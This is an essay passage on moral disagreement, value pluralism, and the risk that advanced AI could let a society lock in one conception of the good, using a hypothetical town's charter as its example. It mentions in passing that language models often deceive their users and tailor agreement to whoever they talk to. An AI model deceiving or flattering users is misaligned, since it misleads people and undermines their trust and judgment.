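Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), reject the assumption that reasonable people would eventually agree under ideal conditions. They compare this assumption to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They choose to treat deep disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it. Courts, legislatures, traffic laws and habits of compromise already let people with different values do this. They also think that a search for humanity's true values, such as Yudkowsky's, risks coercion because it treats people who disagree as mistaken.

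Leibo and colleagues support this by pointing out that many disagreements have survived better education and more time to think. This is only weak evidence about ideal conditions, since nobody has ever lived in them, but it is much better evidence that a town should not make its plans depend on agreement. Peaceful coexistence is still an incomplete aim. A society can settle its citizens' disputes peacefully while keeping slaves, and the people it excludes may be the ones it wrongs most. Leibo and colleagues allow firm rules against extreme acts such as war crimes, which they defend as practical tools rather than timeless truths.

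*Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026) records a disagreement between Davidad and Gabriel, who both work on AI risk. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured. Davidad thinks goodness is one, and that recent language models have begun to grasp it. If he is right, people who start with different views of what is good could converge on the same one. Gabriel replies that nobody has found any such concept. If morality were like calculus, he would expect an agreed definition and classes of solved problems. Davidad answers that mathematicians could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral.

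Gabriel and Davidad make some progress on what would count as evidence. Gabriel would be impressed by reliable solutions to coordination problems, or by answers to old disputes about euthanasia and prisons that became common knowledge for good reasons. Davidad predicts that many classic moral dilemmas will largely dissolve by 2032. His present confidence is weak evidence because he regained it through conversations with language models. The models learned from human writing and adapt to the person they are talking to, so their agreement with him is not independent. He accepts that this should make some people suspicious, and that the models still often deceive their users.

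### Lock-in

Every procedure for correcting mistakes fails if a society can no longer act on what it learns. Lock-in is a state in which institutions fix one conception of the good so firmly that later correction is unlikely. Forethought prefers a wider definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run future goes from quite uncertain to much less uncertain. The feature need not stay the same, since a society could be locked into an endless cycle of booms and crashes.

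So far, rulers have died and have been unable to control what their successors believe. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove both limits. A government could give an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and use an original copy to check that later versions had not drifted. People might also live indefinitely or choose their descendants' values.

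Leaders might be able to turn temporary power into lasting power. If they were secure for 10 years, they could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. But if each step had a 90 percent chance of success, they would have only a 59 percent chance of completing five steps, which would cover 310 years, and their chances would keep falling towards zero with further steps. To last indefinitely, they would need the risk of failure to shrink quickly with each step. *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives some reasons to expect this, such as better forecasting and fewer rivals.

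*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that events this century could shape the distant future but finds no evidence that anyone can predict how those events will change its value. This is a fair objection to confident plans for the far future. It weakens the case for avoiding lock-in less, because that case rests on not knowing which conception of the good is right.

### What should be hard to undo

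Keeping everything open to revision is dangerous too. A majority that can change any rule can abolish elections, and then nobody can correct its other mistakes. Forethought notes that people may think it reckless not to lock in their values when a fascist movement might one day take over. But fascists can make the same argument about democrats, so the argument alone cannot show which values to protect.

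A constitution can prevent later majorities from making certain changes, and much depends on which changes it rules out. Since 1949, Germany's has forbidden amendments that would remove its protection of human dignity or its democratic order. This protects people's ability to object and vote. In 1861, the American Congress proposed an amendment that would have prevented any later amendment from giving it the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified the proposal, which would have protected a wrong from people's objections.

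The town could follow the German example and make it hard to take away anyone's right to vote, speak or leave, while an ordinary majority decides on projects and taxes. It would still have to decide how hard to make it. If changing the charter takes two-thirds of the votes, groups A and B can together deprive C of the vote, because they have exactly 600 of the 900. A three-quarters rule would prevent this, but it would let 226 residents block the correction of a bad clause. Requiring two votes with an election in between would help against a brief panic, but not against a majority that still wants the change after the election.

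None of these rights helps animals or future people. The charter could provide for someone to speak for them, but that person would have to start from what the town now believes is good for them.
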